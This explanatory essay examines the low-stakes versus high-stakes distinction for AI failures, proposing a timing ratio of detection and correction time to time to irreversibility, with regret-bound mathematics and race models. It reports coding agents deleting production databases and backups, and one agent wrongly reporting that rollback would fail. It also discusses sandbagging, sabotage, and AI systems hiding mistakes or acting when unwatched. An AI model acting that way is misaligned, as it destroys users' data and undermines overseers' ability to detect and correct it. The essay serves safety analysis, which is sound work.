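# Reversibility and detection time as the scale behind low-stakes and high-stakes AI failures

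## What do low stakes and high stakes mean for AI failures?

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, distinguish between low-stakes settings, where the main worry is failures that do harm slowly, and high-stakes settings, where it is failures that do harm almost at once. In a low-stakes setting, no small group of decisions matters much, so only the system's average behaviour over a long time counts. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions, or a short time, can cause unacceptable harm. An agent that drafts customer emails for a person to check and send would ordinarily be in a low-stakes setting, and an agent that controls the breakers of a power grid in a high-stakes one.

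Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the distinction in April 2021. He informally defined a setting as low-stakes if any handful of the system's decisions matters very little, so that what matters is its average behaviour over a long time. That time must be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system on it. If an AI system in a low-stakes setting starts to grab resources or tamper with its own training, its developers keep collecting data and retraining, and its behaviour changes before anything irreversible has happened.

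Christiano assumed low stakes to get an easier problem to work on. Developers have to find a good objective to train a system on, and they also have to worry about distributional shift, meaning that the system will meet situations unlike those in its training. Distributional shift matters less when stakes are low, because the system may behave badly for a while in a new situation, but retraining corrects it before its mistakes do much harm. Christiano also gave a formal version of the assumption, which bounds how far the system's total results may fall short of an aligned system's. The assumption is about the deployment, not the character of the AI system.

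A low-stakes setting can still be unsafe. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Even there, things can get steadily worse if people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing.

A second pair of terms, "concentrated" and "diffuse", describes failures rather than settings. A concentrated failure causes harm through few actions or in a short time, before review can catch it, while the harm from a diffuse failure builds up over many actions and a long time. Developers already use similar terms. Anthropic's 2026 sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 lists "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research (sandbagging is deliberate underperformance) separately from "targeted sabotage" of the same research.

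The distinction between concentrated and diffuse applies to failures, and is separate from the distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes, which applies to settings. Calling a failure concentrated identifies what kind of failure occurred, and so which safeguard was too slow or monitored the wrong place. Calling a setting low-stakes simplifies the problem by assuming that no concentrated failure could do unacceptable harm, so that we can ask what difficulties remain. An agent with full access to a company's servers is in a high-stakes setting whatever it does there, but if it spends six months putting small errors into hundreds of reports, the failure is still diffuse.

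### What a developer may argue in each setting

The division between low and high stakes matters most when a developer has to show that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, gives the fullest example. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated deployment. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for a fixed period, say 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The agent is trained through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who is right.

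The argument has four steps. First, training has taught the system to play the debate game well. Second, a system that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases. Third, continued retraining keeps that fraction below a limit ε while the system is in use. Fourth, errors at that rate cannot produce an unacceptable outcome.

The last step is to count errors. Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, and n the number of actions the agent takes before the reset. If the error rate is at most ε, the expected number of errors is at most nε. For example, an agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of one in a thousand is expected to make one error. Suppose the errors are independent. If serious sabotage needs 20 bad actions, the chance of reaching 20 is negligible. If it needs only one, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰,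 or about 63%. The same error rate therefore supports a safety argument only in the first case. Buhl and colleagues make the stricter assumption that each error does the worst it could. They also require that separate runs cannot coordinate, since otherwise errors would add up from one run to the next.

In a high-stakes setting, the fourth step fails by definition. The third also fails, because retraining corrects a system only after the harm is done. The developer must instead show in advance that the system's good behavior in training will continue in use, a claim Buhl and colleagues consider much harder to defend. They concede that the low-stakes claim probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, and they do not think current techniques make the argument strong even in the low-stakes case.

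An older experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows how far average and worst-case performance can diverge. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter the output of a story-writing model so that no character was injured in a new sentence. An injury that got through stood in for a catastrophe. On ordinary test examples, the first version of the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages. The final version, after three rounds of training on examples written to defeat it, also missed 2. But contractors using a software tool to search for failures needed 13 minutes on average to find one in the first version and 26 in the final version. The two misses might be all that a developer needs to report in a low-stakes setting, but the 26 minutes are more worrying in a high-stakes one, because a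 determined person could still find a failure in under half an hour.

Worst-case arguments usually call for acting before the harm occurs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) supports this with a formal result: review and reversibility cannot substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible, because neither reduces the part of the harm that nobody can undo. Its model treats expected harm as the product of three factors (the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and how widely the harm spreads) and considers review, reversibility and prevention as ways to reduce it.

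The same difficulty arises in a safety case for an agent that writes code. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a 2026 paper, considers a defeater, which is a claim that would undermine a step of the safety case if true. The developer promises to take the agent down once someone confirms that it is scheming, but its code may have reached a product by then. The paper proposes letting no code through until it has passed review. Some problems will still be found later, and the developer then traces everything the agent has contributed since its last clean baseline, removes it from every build and checks it again. This second measure helps only with harm that is still reversible when the check begins.

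### The timeline of a failure

Whether a correction comes in time depends on a sequence of events, which Grigorev (2026) traces hour by hour for an ordinary accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He ran an online course platform on Amazon's cloud and was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a different website. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that builds and destroys cloud infrastructure according to a stored description, but it used an old description that included the course platform. When it ran Terraform's "destroy" command to remove some duplicates, it also deleted the platform, a database holding two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic snapshots of that database.

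| Stage | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The agent runs the destroy command | Thursday, about 11 p.m. |
| First sign | Grigorev finds the course platform down | Shortly afterwards |
| Detection | Amazon's console shows that the database is gone, and the agent confirms it | Still about 11 p.m. |
| Decision | He contacts Amazon and pays for faster support | About midnight |
| Correction | Support finds a hidden snapshot at 12:30 a.m. and restores it | Complete on Friday, about 10 p.m. |
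| Point of no return | Amazon no longer has any copy | Never reached |

Detection latency is the time from a harmful act to the moment someone able to respond recognises it. Here it was a matter of minutes. The condition "able to respond" is important, since a student who found the site down that night would have seen the first sign without being in a position to do anything about it. Correction time runs from detection until the harm has stopped and, where possible, someone has undone it, which took about 23 hours. Time to irreversibility runs from the act to the point after which nobody can undo the harm. The timing ratio puts the three together:

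timing ratio = (detection latency + correction time) ÷ time to irreversibility

If the ratio is below 1, the correction comes in time. Grigorev does not report how long Amazon would have kept the hidden snapshot. If it had been 48 hours, the ratio would have been about 0.5. At 12 hours, with restoration no faster, the ratio would have been about 1.9 and he would have lost the data, even though he noticed the deletion almost at once. The ratio applies to one harm at a time. Amazon's restoration brought back more than 1.9 million rows of students' answers, but it could not undo the day the students spent without the platform.

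Detection is therefore only the start of a response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the stages as detect, understand, decide and intervene, though they may overlap. For example, an automatic limit can act on a warning before anyone understands the cause. Once the effects have spread to other systems, stopping the source prevents further damage but doesn't undo the earlier damage. *SoK* (2026) criticises research on critical infrastructure for mostly reporting a detector's accuracy or running time, when operators need to know the time from the start of an incident to its effective containment.

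An error that is harder to notice can be worse than a deletion. Suppose Grigorev's agent had left the database in place but written wrong marks into one column, and the only backups were nightly copies kept for seven days. After a week, every surviving copy would contain the wrong marks. If a student complained on the ninth day and the repair took one more, the ratio would be 10 ÷ 7, or about 1.4, and the original marks would be gone. If the copies were kept for thirty days, the same mistake would give a ratio of 0.33, and the original marks could still be restored.

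People involved in an accident are more likely to misjudge the time to irreversibility than any other quantity in the ratio. In July 2025, an agent built by the software company Replit deleted a production database and at first reported that a rollback would not work, but the user recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025).

In an April 2026 case, the company that stored the data was also wrong about whether a deletion could be undone. An agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, deleted the firm's database and its backups in nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026). Railway, a cloud provider, stored the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted data through the website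 had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had told another customer that a deletion through the programming interface was permanent. PocketOS first received equally discouraging news, but Railway then recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface.

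That last change altered the stakes of the deployment without changing the agent. If the agent issued the same command in error, the customer would now have two days to notice and reverse it. This suggests the thesis to be tested, that the distinction between low and high stakes stands in for a comparison between how long a harm takes to become irreversible and how long people take to detect and correct it. The timing ratio is the second time divided by the first. A setting would be low-stakes if this ratio stays well below 1 for every harm that matters, and high-stakes if it doesn't for at least one of them.

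Part of Christiano's definition counts decisions, which can be converted into time using the system's speed. If an unacceptable outcome takes 20 bad actions, and an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour with one error in a thousand, the errors take about 20 hours to accumulate. At ten times the speed, they take two hours. A team that needs five hours to detect and correct the problem would be in time with the slower agent but too late with the faster one, even though the error rate is the same. The conversion doesn't help when a single action does all the harm and nobody can undo it even a moment later. The time to irreversibility is then zero, and no improvement in detection or correction can bring the ratio below 1.

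## Does the formal definition of low stakes draw a line or a scale?

Christiano's formal definition of low stakes describes a scale. It consists of three quantities, each of which can be larger or smaller by any amount, and a bound on how far an AI system may fall short of an aligned one. His informal wording suggests a line between cases where a handful of decisions matters very little and cases where it doesn't.

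The system receives inputs one after another and produces an output for each, such as a sentence, a piece of code or a command to a machine. Each output counts as a decision, and T is the number of decisions over the whole deployment.

The Greek letter ρ (rho) limits how much value any one decision can destroy, and it already depends on how reversible the system's actions are. Christiano defines the utility of a decision as the expected value of everything that follows if an aligned system makes every later decision. The value of ρ is the largest possible difference in utility between two outputs at the same moment. Because the aligned system takes over afterwards, a mistake it can repair reduces utility only by the effort of repairing it. Deleting a file that has a backup therefore loses little, while deleting the only copy loses the file's full value.

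The retraining latency, k, is the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on what it has just done. If k is 500, the system that makes decision 1,500 has learned only from the first 1,000 decisions. If k is 1, the developers retrain after every decision. Collecting data and retraining both take time, so k roughly measures detection latency plus correction time, but in decisions instead of hours.

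Christiano calls the goal met if the system's total utility falls short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). He doesn't specify the constant. Researchers call this shortfall regret. A system that never learned could lose ρ on each of T decisions, or ρT in total. √T grows much more slowly than T, reaching 100 after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million, so the allowed average loss per decision shrinks as T grows.

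### Where the square root comes from

The derivation begins by splitting the total loss into the losses from single decisions. Suppose an aligned system would achieve a utility of 100 from start to finish. The actual system's first decision loses 1, so an aligned system that took over at that point could reach only 99. The second decision loses 2, which leaves 97, and the third loses nothing because it is as good as an aligned system's. The total loss is 3, the sum of the losses from the three decisions. The losses always add up this way because each decision starts from the position the previous one left.

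The remaining step is to keep the sum small. This is the subject of online learning, the study of systems that learn while they act. Its simplest method is online gradient descent, in which the learner adjusts its parameters slightly after each decision, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a text on optimisation for machine learning, gives the standard guarantee that the regret after T decisions is at most 3GD√T, where G limits how steeply the loss can change and D is the width of the range of possible parameters. In Christiano's bound, ρ takes the place of G and D, which together limit how much one decision can matter. He goes through the argument only for k = 1 and expects larger values to work in basically the same way.

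In general, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves this with costs that depend on coin flips. Nobody can predict a fair coin, so every learner breaks even on average. But after T flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √T, and the best fixed choice in hindsight would have gained about that much. Every learner therefore has regret of order √T on average relative to that choice.

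### How much is at risk before retraining

The product ρk is the loss if all k decisions before the next retraining go as badly as possible. Christiano describes it as the total damage that AI systems can do before retraining. He considers the bound meaningful only if ρk is small relative to the total value at stake, but he does not say how small.

Suppose one decision can destroy at most a fraction ρ = 1/100,000 of everything at stake, and a system makes 1,000 decisions an hour. If retraining takes an hour, the system makes k = 1,000 decisions in that time, and the most that could be lost, ρk, is 1% of the total. If retraining takes 100 hours, k is 100,000 and everything could be lost. The table ignores constants and includes cases with more copies of the system, each working at the same speed.

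| Time until retraining | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 hour | 1% | 10% | Everything |
| 10 hours | 10% | Everything | Everything |
| 100 hours | Everything | Everything | Everything |

Ten copies have the same effect as a tenfold delay, because k counts decisions rather than hours. The literature on online learning counts delay the same way. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) defines the delay of a prediction as the number of further predictions the learner makes before it receives feedback on that one. Its example is a recommendation system that serves many users at once and learns what a user clicked on only after that user's session ends. If a company triples the number of its agents and each review takes as long as before, k triples.

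The figures for many copies assume that all of them fail together. They could do so without communicating, since copies of one model could all start to misbehave on the same date. Running a single copy and reviewing each action before the next would bring k down to 1, but would also remove most of the speed that made the agents useful.

The percentages in the table are timing ratios measured in decisions instead of hours. In the example, it takes 100,000 of the worst possible decisions, or 100 hours for one copy, to lose everything. Retraining after one hour gives a ratio of 1/100, and retraining after 100 hours gives a ratio of 1. If V is the total at stake, the ratio is k divided by V/ρ, or ρk/V. At a ratio of 1, a total loss could come before the first correction, but a developer may well find 10% or 1% unacceptable too. When a single irreparable error can destroy everything at stake,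 ρ equals V and the bound is useless however small k is.

This conversion works only if harm adds up evenly, and often it doesn't. Take the earlier example of sabotage that needs 20 bad actions, and suppose the first 19 do no harm on their own. Christiano's measure counts those 19 as harmless, because an aligned system that took over would never carry out the twentieth. The whole loss is therefore assigned to the twentieth action, so ρ equals V. The formal definition makes this a high-stakes setting even for a developer who retrains after every five actions and would normally stop the sabotage long before it was complete. Under the informal definition, the setting could still be low-stakes if 20 decisions are more than "a handful".

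### What a longer delay costs

In the example above, the total at stake was fixed. Christiano also points out that the loss eventually becomes small if the deployment lasts long enough. For this to be true, the value at stake has to grow with the deployment. Let each decision earn a value v on average, so that T decisions earn vT. To keep the loss below a fraction δ of that value, we need

ρk√T < δvT, and therefore T > (ρk/δv)².

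Because k is squared, ten times the latency requires a deployment a hundred times as long. Suppose the worst decision wastes as much value as an ordinary one produces (ρ = v), the tolerated loss is 10%, and the system again makes 1,000 decisions an hour. If developers retrain every six minutes, k is 100 and T has to be a million decisions, which takes about six weeks. If they retrain every hour, T has to be 100 million decisions, which takes more than 11 years.

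A system that guards something of fixed value, such as a company's only customer database, does not benefit from time in this way, because the bound keeps growing with √T while the database's value stays the same. With the figures from the first example and a one-hour latency, the bound exceeds the total value after 10,000 decisions, or ten hours. After that, the bound no longer rules out a total loss, though this does not mean that one will occur.

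Results on delayed feedback show that the factor of a hundred is too pessimistic. Weinberger and Ordentlich, in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (2002), considered a decision maker who sees outcomes only after a delay, such as a computer that has to fetch data into fast memory before it knows which data a program will need. They proved that subsampling, which splits the sequence among several separate learners, gives the smallest worst-case regret. With k = 3, for example, one learner makes decisions 1, 4, 7 and so on, another makes 2, 5, 8, and a third makes 3, 6, 9. Each learner receives feedback on its last decision before its next turn, so none of them experiences any delay.

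The improved bound follows in two lines. Each of the k learners makes T/k decisions and so has a regret of about ρ√(T/k). Together they have k times that:

k × ρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT).

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extended the method to delays that vary and to feedback that reveals only part of the result. They also explain why no method can do better in the worst case when feedback is complete. An adversary can keep the outcome the same for k decisions in a row and then change it. The learner must make all k decisions before it sees the first result, so it effectively plays T/k rounds with k times as much at stake in each.

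Ryabchenko and colleagues give the best achievable regret for a fixed delay d as proportional to √(T(d + 1)). Christiano's k is d + 1, because k = 1 means no delay. So √(kT) does replace k√T, at least for convex losses (explained below) and a fixed delay. Christiano's bound still holds, because a system that meets the tighter bound also meets his, but it overstates the effect of latency. Under the tighter bound, the deployment has to be longer than k(ρ/δv)², so ten times the latency requires a deployment only ten times as long. In the example above, ten hours are enough with retraining every six minutes, and 100 hours (about four days, instead of 11 years) are enough with retraining every hour.

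Delay can do even less harm when each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution. Joulani and colleagues found that delay only adds to regret in these stochastic problems, whereas it multiplies regret in adversarial ones, where outcomes may follow any pattern. If the loss without delay is about ρ√T, the loss with delay in a stochastic problem is about ρ√T + ρk. The added ρk corresponds to Christiano's "damage before retraining", which is incurred only once. The following table compares the three formulas for a deployment of a million decisions, ignoring constants and giving each loss as a share of the worst possible, ρT.

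| Retraining latency (k) | Christiano's bound, ρk√T | Delayed feedback, adversarial, ρ√(kT) | Delayed feedback, stochastic, ρ√T + ρk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | Above 100% | 10% | 1.1% |

The last column assumes that the future resembles the past. This assumption fails under distributional shift, so the adversarial column is the safer guide. But its guarantee holds only if the length of a delay doesn't depend on the decision. An AI system that hides its mistakes violates this condition, because feedback then takes longest on its worst decisions.

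Real delays also vary. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that the loss from delay depends on the sum of all delays, not on the longest one. If 99% of a million decisions get immediate feedback and feedback on each of the other 10,000 arrives 100,000 decisions later, the sum is the same as if every delay had lasted 1,000 decisions. The bound is also the same, at about 33,000 times ρ, including the loss that would occur without delay. If the learner ignores the 10,000 slow cases, it loses at most ρ on each, and the total falls to about 11,000 times ρ. Late feedback on a few decisions is harmless here only because ρ is small for those decisions too. If the actions that take longest to check could also do the most damage, as might be true of changes to a security system, ignoring them would be a mistake.

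If the delay grows in proportion to the length of the deployment, the guarantee fails altogether. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) describes a forecaster who predicts one coin flip once, a second flip ten times, a third a hundred times and so on, and who learns each result only after making all the predictions about it. The best forecast is always 50%. But the latest flip accounts for about nine-tenths of all predictions so far, so whenever it lands heads, a gambler who always bets on heads has done much better overall than a forecaster who says 50%. No forecaster can bring average regret to zero against both this gambler and one who always bets on tails. This matches the formula, since √(kT) is proportional to T when k is. An agent would come close to this case if its projects kept getting longer and its developers could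 judge each one only at its end.

### Assumptions behind the bound

All of these results depend on the system learning from the right signal. Christiano's derivation first assumes that developers can compute the utility of each decision exactly. He accepts that they can't, since which decision was best may depend on facts that nobody learns for years, so he settles for a system that does as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what is known at the time. If the objective is wrong, for example because it rewards reports that merely look convincing, faster retraining only makes the system learn the wrong objective sooner. A constant error per decision then adds a loss that grows in proportion to T.

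The square-root bound also requires convex losses. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. The losses of neural networks have many dips where training can get stuck, so the theorem does not apply to them. Christiano offers a heuristic argument instead. If training fails to find the best parameters, this should hurt an aligned model about as much as a misaligned one, and it is fair to compare the trained model with the best one that training can reach. But this assumes that an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one. Christiano replies that any satisfactory alignment method would have to show this anyway. That is reasonable for a research programme, but a developer who wants to rely on the bound today has no proof that it holds. Christiano considered the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with the theory and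 said he would change his view if new ones were not.

A smaller gap is that online learning usually compares the learner with one fixed choice, while Christiano compares the system with an aligned counterpart that improves along with it. He expects similar methods to cover this case.

The most important assumption for the timing question is that feedback reveals errors. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) classifies problems in which the learner does not directly see its losses. One example is a spam filter that can only label each message as spam or not spam and never finds out whether it was right. The paper calls this problem "hopeless", because regret grows in proportion to the number of messages. The filter does better if it can also answer "don't know", which carries a fixed penalty but returns useful information. If that penalty is at most half the penalty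 for a mistake, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of messages. If it is higher, regret grows with the number of messages to the power 2/3. For a million messages, ignoring constants, regret is about 1,000 when the penalty for "don't know" is low, 10,000 when it is high, and a fixed share of the million when the filter gets no information.

A developer who pays experts to check a sample of an agent's work gets the same kind of information. If the experts cannot recognise the errors even on close inspection, the agent is in the position of the filter without a third option. Retraining every minute would not help, because the new data would contain no sign that anything is wrong. This is the formal counterpart of Christiano's world of safeguards, which slowly gets worse. In the timing ratio, k may be tiny while detection latency has no limit. The two quantities agree only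 when the retraining data reveal the harm.

### How long is long enough?

Another objection is that the definition gives no length of time or number of actions that would be enough to make a setting low-stakes. Christiano lets the deployment run for as long as necessary for √T to become small relative to T. This simplifies the mathematics, but real deployments end, and some kinds of feedback are so slow that they would arrive only a few times before then.

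Divided by the worst possible loss, ρT, the tighter bound becomes √(k/T). T/k is the number of rounds of feedback and retraining that developers can complete, so this fraction is one divided by the square root of the number of rounds. A five-year deployment with hourly retraining has almost 44,000 rounds, which gives a bound of about 0.5%. If developers can judge decisions only by their results a year later, the same deployment has five rounds and the bound is 45%. Lowering it to 10% would take 100 rounds, or a century. Labor-intensive reviews also limit the number of rounds. If a large team needs six weeks to examine an agent's work properly, it can do so only eight times a year.

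The number of checks also matters when each is unlikely to succeed. If an audit of a randomly chosen action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing one kind of sabotage, 100 audits have about a 10% chance of exposing it at least once, and 3,000 have about a 95% chance. A bound only on what happens eventually is the same for a company that can run 100 audits as for one that can run 3,000.

The objection does not count against Christiano's intended use of the definition, since researchers can work on his simplified problem without knowing which deployments qualify. A developer deciding whether to release a system does need to know, and has to supply the length of the deployment and the tolerable loss, which the definition leaves open. In the earlier example of a five-year deployment, the worst decision wastes as much as an ordinary one earns. If the developer accepts a loss of 10%, that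 setting counts as low-stakes as long as retraining takes no more than about 18 days. If the developer accepts only 1%, the limit is a little over four hours.

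## How can the time to irreversible harm be set against the time to detect and correct it?

Christiano's bound treats retraining latency as a known number. In a real incident, nobody knows beforehand how soon the harm will occur or be noticed, so the chance of a timely correction depends on how much both times vary. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI to check the security of computer systems, models this as a race. T_H is the time from the start of an incident to the harm, T_D is the time to detection, and M is the time from detection until a countermeasure takes effect. The response prevents the harm if T_D + M is shorter than T_H.

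Let S_H(t) be the probability that the harm has still not arrived after a time t. If the response always took 40 seconds, the chance of prevention would be S_H(40). Since response times vary, we have to average over them, which is what the letter E stands for:

P(prevention) = E[S_H(T_D + M)]

The formula assumes that the timing of the harm is independent of the timing of the response, which would be false for an AI system that waits to act until nobody is watching.

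### A worked race

In the simplest version, harm arrives at a constant rate α, detection occurs at a constant rate γ, and the countermeasure always takes m seconds. The mean time to impact is then 1/α and the mean time to detection is 1/γ. Because the rate is constant, a harm that has not arrived after a minute is as likely to arrive in the next second as it was in the first, and the probability that it has not arrived by time t is S_H(t) = e^(−αt).

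Suppose detection comes at time t. The countermeasure takes effect at t + m, and the probability that the harm has not arrived by then is e^(−α(t+m)). The probability density of detection at time t is γe^(−γt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible values of t gives

∫₀^∞ γe^(−γt) · e^(−α(t+m)) dt = γ/(α+γ) · e^(−αm).

The fraction γ/(α+γ) is the chance that detection comes before the harm. The factor e^(−αm) is the chance that the harm is still at least m seconds away at detection, given that detection came first.

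In the paper's example, the mean time to impact is 50 seconds and the mean time to detection is 10 seconds, so α = 0.02 and γ = 0.1. If the countermeasure works at once, the chance of prevention is 0.1/0.12, or 83%. A 30-second delay multiplies this by e^(−0.6), or 0.55, which lowers it to 46%. With this delay, even instant detection would raise the chance only to 55%, because 45% of harms occur within 30 seconds. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured. The table adds intermediate values.

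| Mean detection time | No delay after detection | 15 seconds' delay | 30 seconds' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 83% | 62% | 46% |
| 5 seconds | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| Instant | 100% | 74% | 55% |

Detecting problems twice as fast raises the figure from 46% to 50%, while correcting them twice as fast raises it to 62%. This is partly because correction takes longer than detection here, so halving it saves more time. But even for the same time saved, shortening the countermeasure helps slightly more in this model than shortening the mean detection time.

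The example also shows that a ratio of average times can mislead. Detection and correction together take 40 seconds on average and the harm takes 50, a ratio of 0.8, yet the correction comes too late more than half the time. If the harm always took exactly 50 seconds, the response would succeed whenever detection took less than 20, which happens 86% of the time. But when harm occurs at a constant rate, it often arrives much sooner than average. To prevent 95% of harms, a response of fixed length would have to take no more than about 2.6 seconds, roughly 1/20 of the average time to harm.

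The model assumes that a countermeasure always works and does no harm. If one in ten failed, the 46% would fall to 41%. The model also counts only usable detection, and not every warning is usable. In another example from the same paper, only 1% of an AI system's findings are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. About 48% of the accepted findings are then correct. A team unwilling to shut down a service on those odds has to investigate first, and the time this takes counts towards detection latency.

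Response times also depend on workload. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, a reviewer who can handle μ cases an hour and receives λ cases an hour takes 1/(μ − λ) hours per case on average, including the wait. If the reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour, this is 12 minutes when 5 arrive per hour, an hour when 9 arrive, and 10 hours when 9.9 arrive. A company that adds agents without adding reviewers therefore has less time to catch errors, because the agents make more decisions per hour and each review takes longer to complete.

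In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) ask operators to estimate four things that determine whether people can step in before an AI accident: the delay between the system's output and its effect, how observable the system's state is, how often and how closely people look at it, and how well they could correct a problem once they found it. A rough estimate of the delay, such as minutes or hours, is enough. Observability and attention together determine how long detection takes. Williams and Yampolskiy also point out that operators pay less attention to a highly automated system, understand it less well and get out of practice at taking over. Detection and correction could therefore slow down over the years even if nobody changes the system, so a response time measured at launch may be out of date.

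### Stopping a harm and undoing it

The race model uses the time until impact, while the timing ratio uses the time until the harm becomes irreversible. The two times are the same only if nobody can undo the impact. Otherwise, a response that comes too late to stop the harm may still reverse it.

Suppose the damage in the example remains repairable for 60 seconds after impact, and the repair, like the countermeasure, is complete 30 seconds after detection. The response then succeeds as long as detection comes no more than 30 seconds after impact. It fails only if impact occurs before detection (probability 1/6) and detection then takes more than another 30 seconds (probability e^(−3), or 5%). The chance of avoiding permanent loss is therefore about 99%, although the chance of avoiding the impact is still 46%.

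If w is the time for which damage remains repairable, and w is at least m, the general formula is

P(no permanent loss) = 1 − α/(α+γ) · e^(−γ(w−m)).

If w is shorter than m, it only reduces the delay. For example, a 30-second repair with a 10-second window has the same chance of success as a 20-second countermeasure with no window. Once w is longer than m, faster detection raises the chance of success much more, because γ is then in the exponent. So whether a developer should invest in detection or in correction depends partly on how long the damage remains repairable.

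One incident can therefore have two timing ratios, one for stopping the harm before impact and one for undoing it before it becomes permanent. In Grigorev's accident, the ratio was far above 1 for preventing the outage and below 1 for saving the data.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise treats the ability to interrupt harm and the ability to recover from a catastrophe as separate quantities, but cautions that both may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. Suppose attempts to stop a harm fail in 20% of incidents and attempts to undo it fail in 10%. The loss is permanent in 2% of incidents if the failures are unrelated, but in 10% if whatever makes recovery fail also makes attempts to stop the harm fail. PocketOS had this kind of overlap, because the agent that deleted its database also deleted the backups meant to restore it.

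The same paper considers a loss of human influence permanent once no realistic means of restoring it remains. By this standard, a loss can be permanent even if reversing it is physically possible. For example, a backup doesn't make a deletion reversible if nobody knows the backup exists, or if restoring it would cost more than the data are worth.

### From a deadline to a loss curve

Many harms become irreversible gradually, so they don't fit the single deadline used so far, with everything recoverable before it and nothing after. We can describe them with a loss curve, which shows how the share of the value at stake that is lost for good depends on the time between the harmful act and the completed response.

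Three hypothetical harms all become total after ten hours, but their losses build up differently. If a cloud provider erases the last copy of a deleted database at the ten-hour mark, the loss curve is a step. If an agent pays out a company's money at a steady rate and nobody can get it back, the curve is a straight line. If an error spreads from record to record and doubles its reach every hour, the curve is exponential.

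| Response complete after | Step | Straight line | Doubling every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 5 hours | 0% | 50% | 3% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 80% | 25% |
| 9 hours | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A response that takes five hours has a timing ratio of 0.5 for all three harms, but the permanent losses differ: none of the database, half of the money and 3% of the records. The ratio shows whether the response comes before the loss is total, but not how much has already been lost.

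The curve also determines how much a faster response saves. In the case of the money, each hour saved keeps another 10% of it. For the spreading error, cutting the response from nine hours to eight saves 25% of the records, but cutting it from two hours to one saves only 0.2%. For the database, responding an hour sooner saves the whole database if it moves the response from after the deadline to before it, and saves nothing otherwise.

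When harm accelerates, teams with the same average response time can have very different losses. Suppose one team always needs five hours, and another needs one hour for half its incidents and nine for the rest. Both average five hours, and both lose half the money on average. But with the spreading error, the first team loses 3% of the records, while the second loses 25% on average. A developer who faces accelerating harm needs to know about the slowest responses, such as those at weekends.

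The division between low and high stakes corresponds to a step curve with its deadline at one of two extremes. In the clearest high-stakes settings, the deadline is at zero, so every response is too late. In an ideal low-stakes setting, the deadline is later than any response could be, so people lose nothing by acting slowly. Between these extremes, both the deadline and the shape of the curve can vary.

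Many patterns of loss can be described by the formula (t/τ)^p, which gives the share lost by time t, where τ is the time at which the loss becomes total. With p = 1, the curve is a straight line. With p = 10, only 0.1% is lost halfway to τ, and as p grows further the curve approaches a step at τ. With p = 0.1, 79% is lost after a tenth of the time, and as p approaches zero nearly everything is lost at the start. Small changes in p can therefore turn a sharp deadline into a gradual loss, and then into an almost instant one, with no natural boundary between them.

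The race model is closely related to these curves. If every harm is a step but the deadline differs between incidents, the average loss at time t is the share of deadlines that have passed, 1 − S_H(t). In the example with a mean of 50 seconds, this is 18% after 10 seconds, 45% after 30 and 63% after 50. The average curve is smooth even though each incident is all or nothing. An insurer with thousands of customers may care only about the average. A developer who could not accept even one total loss also needs to know whether 18% means losing 18% in every incident or losing everything in 18% of incidents.

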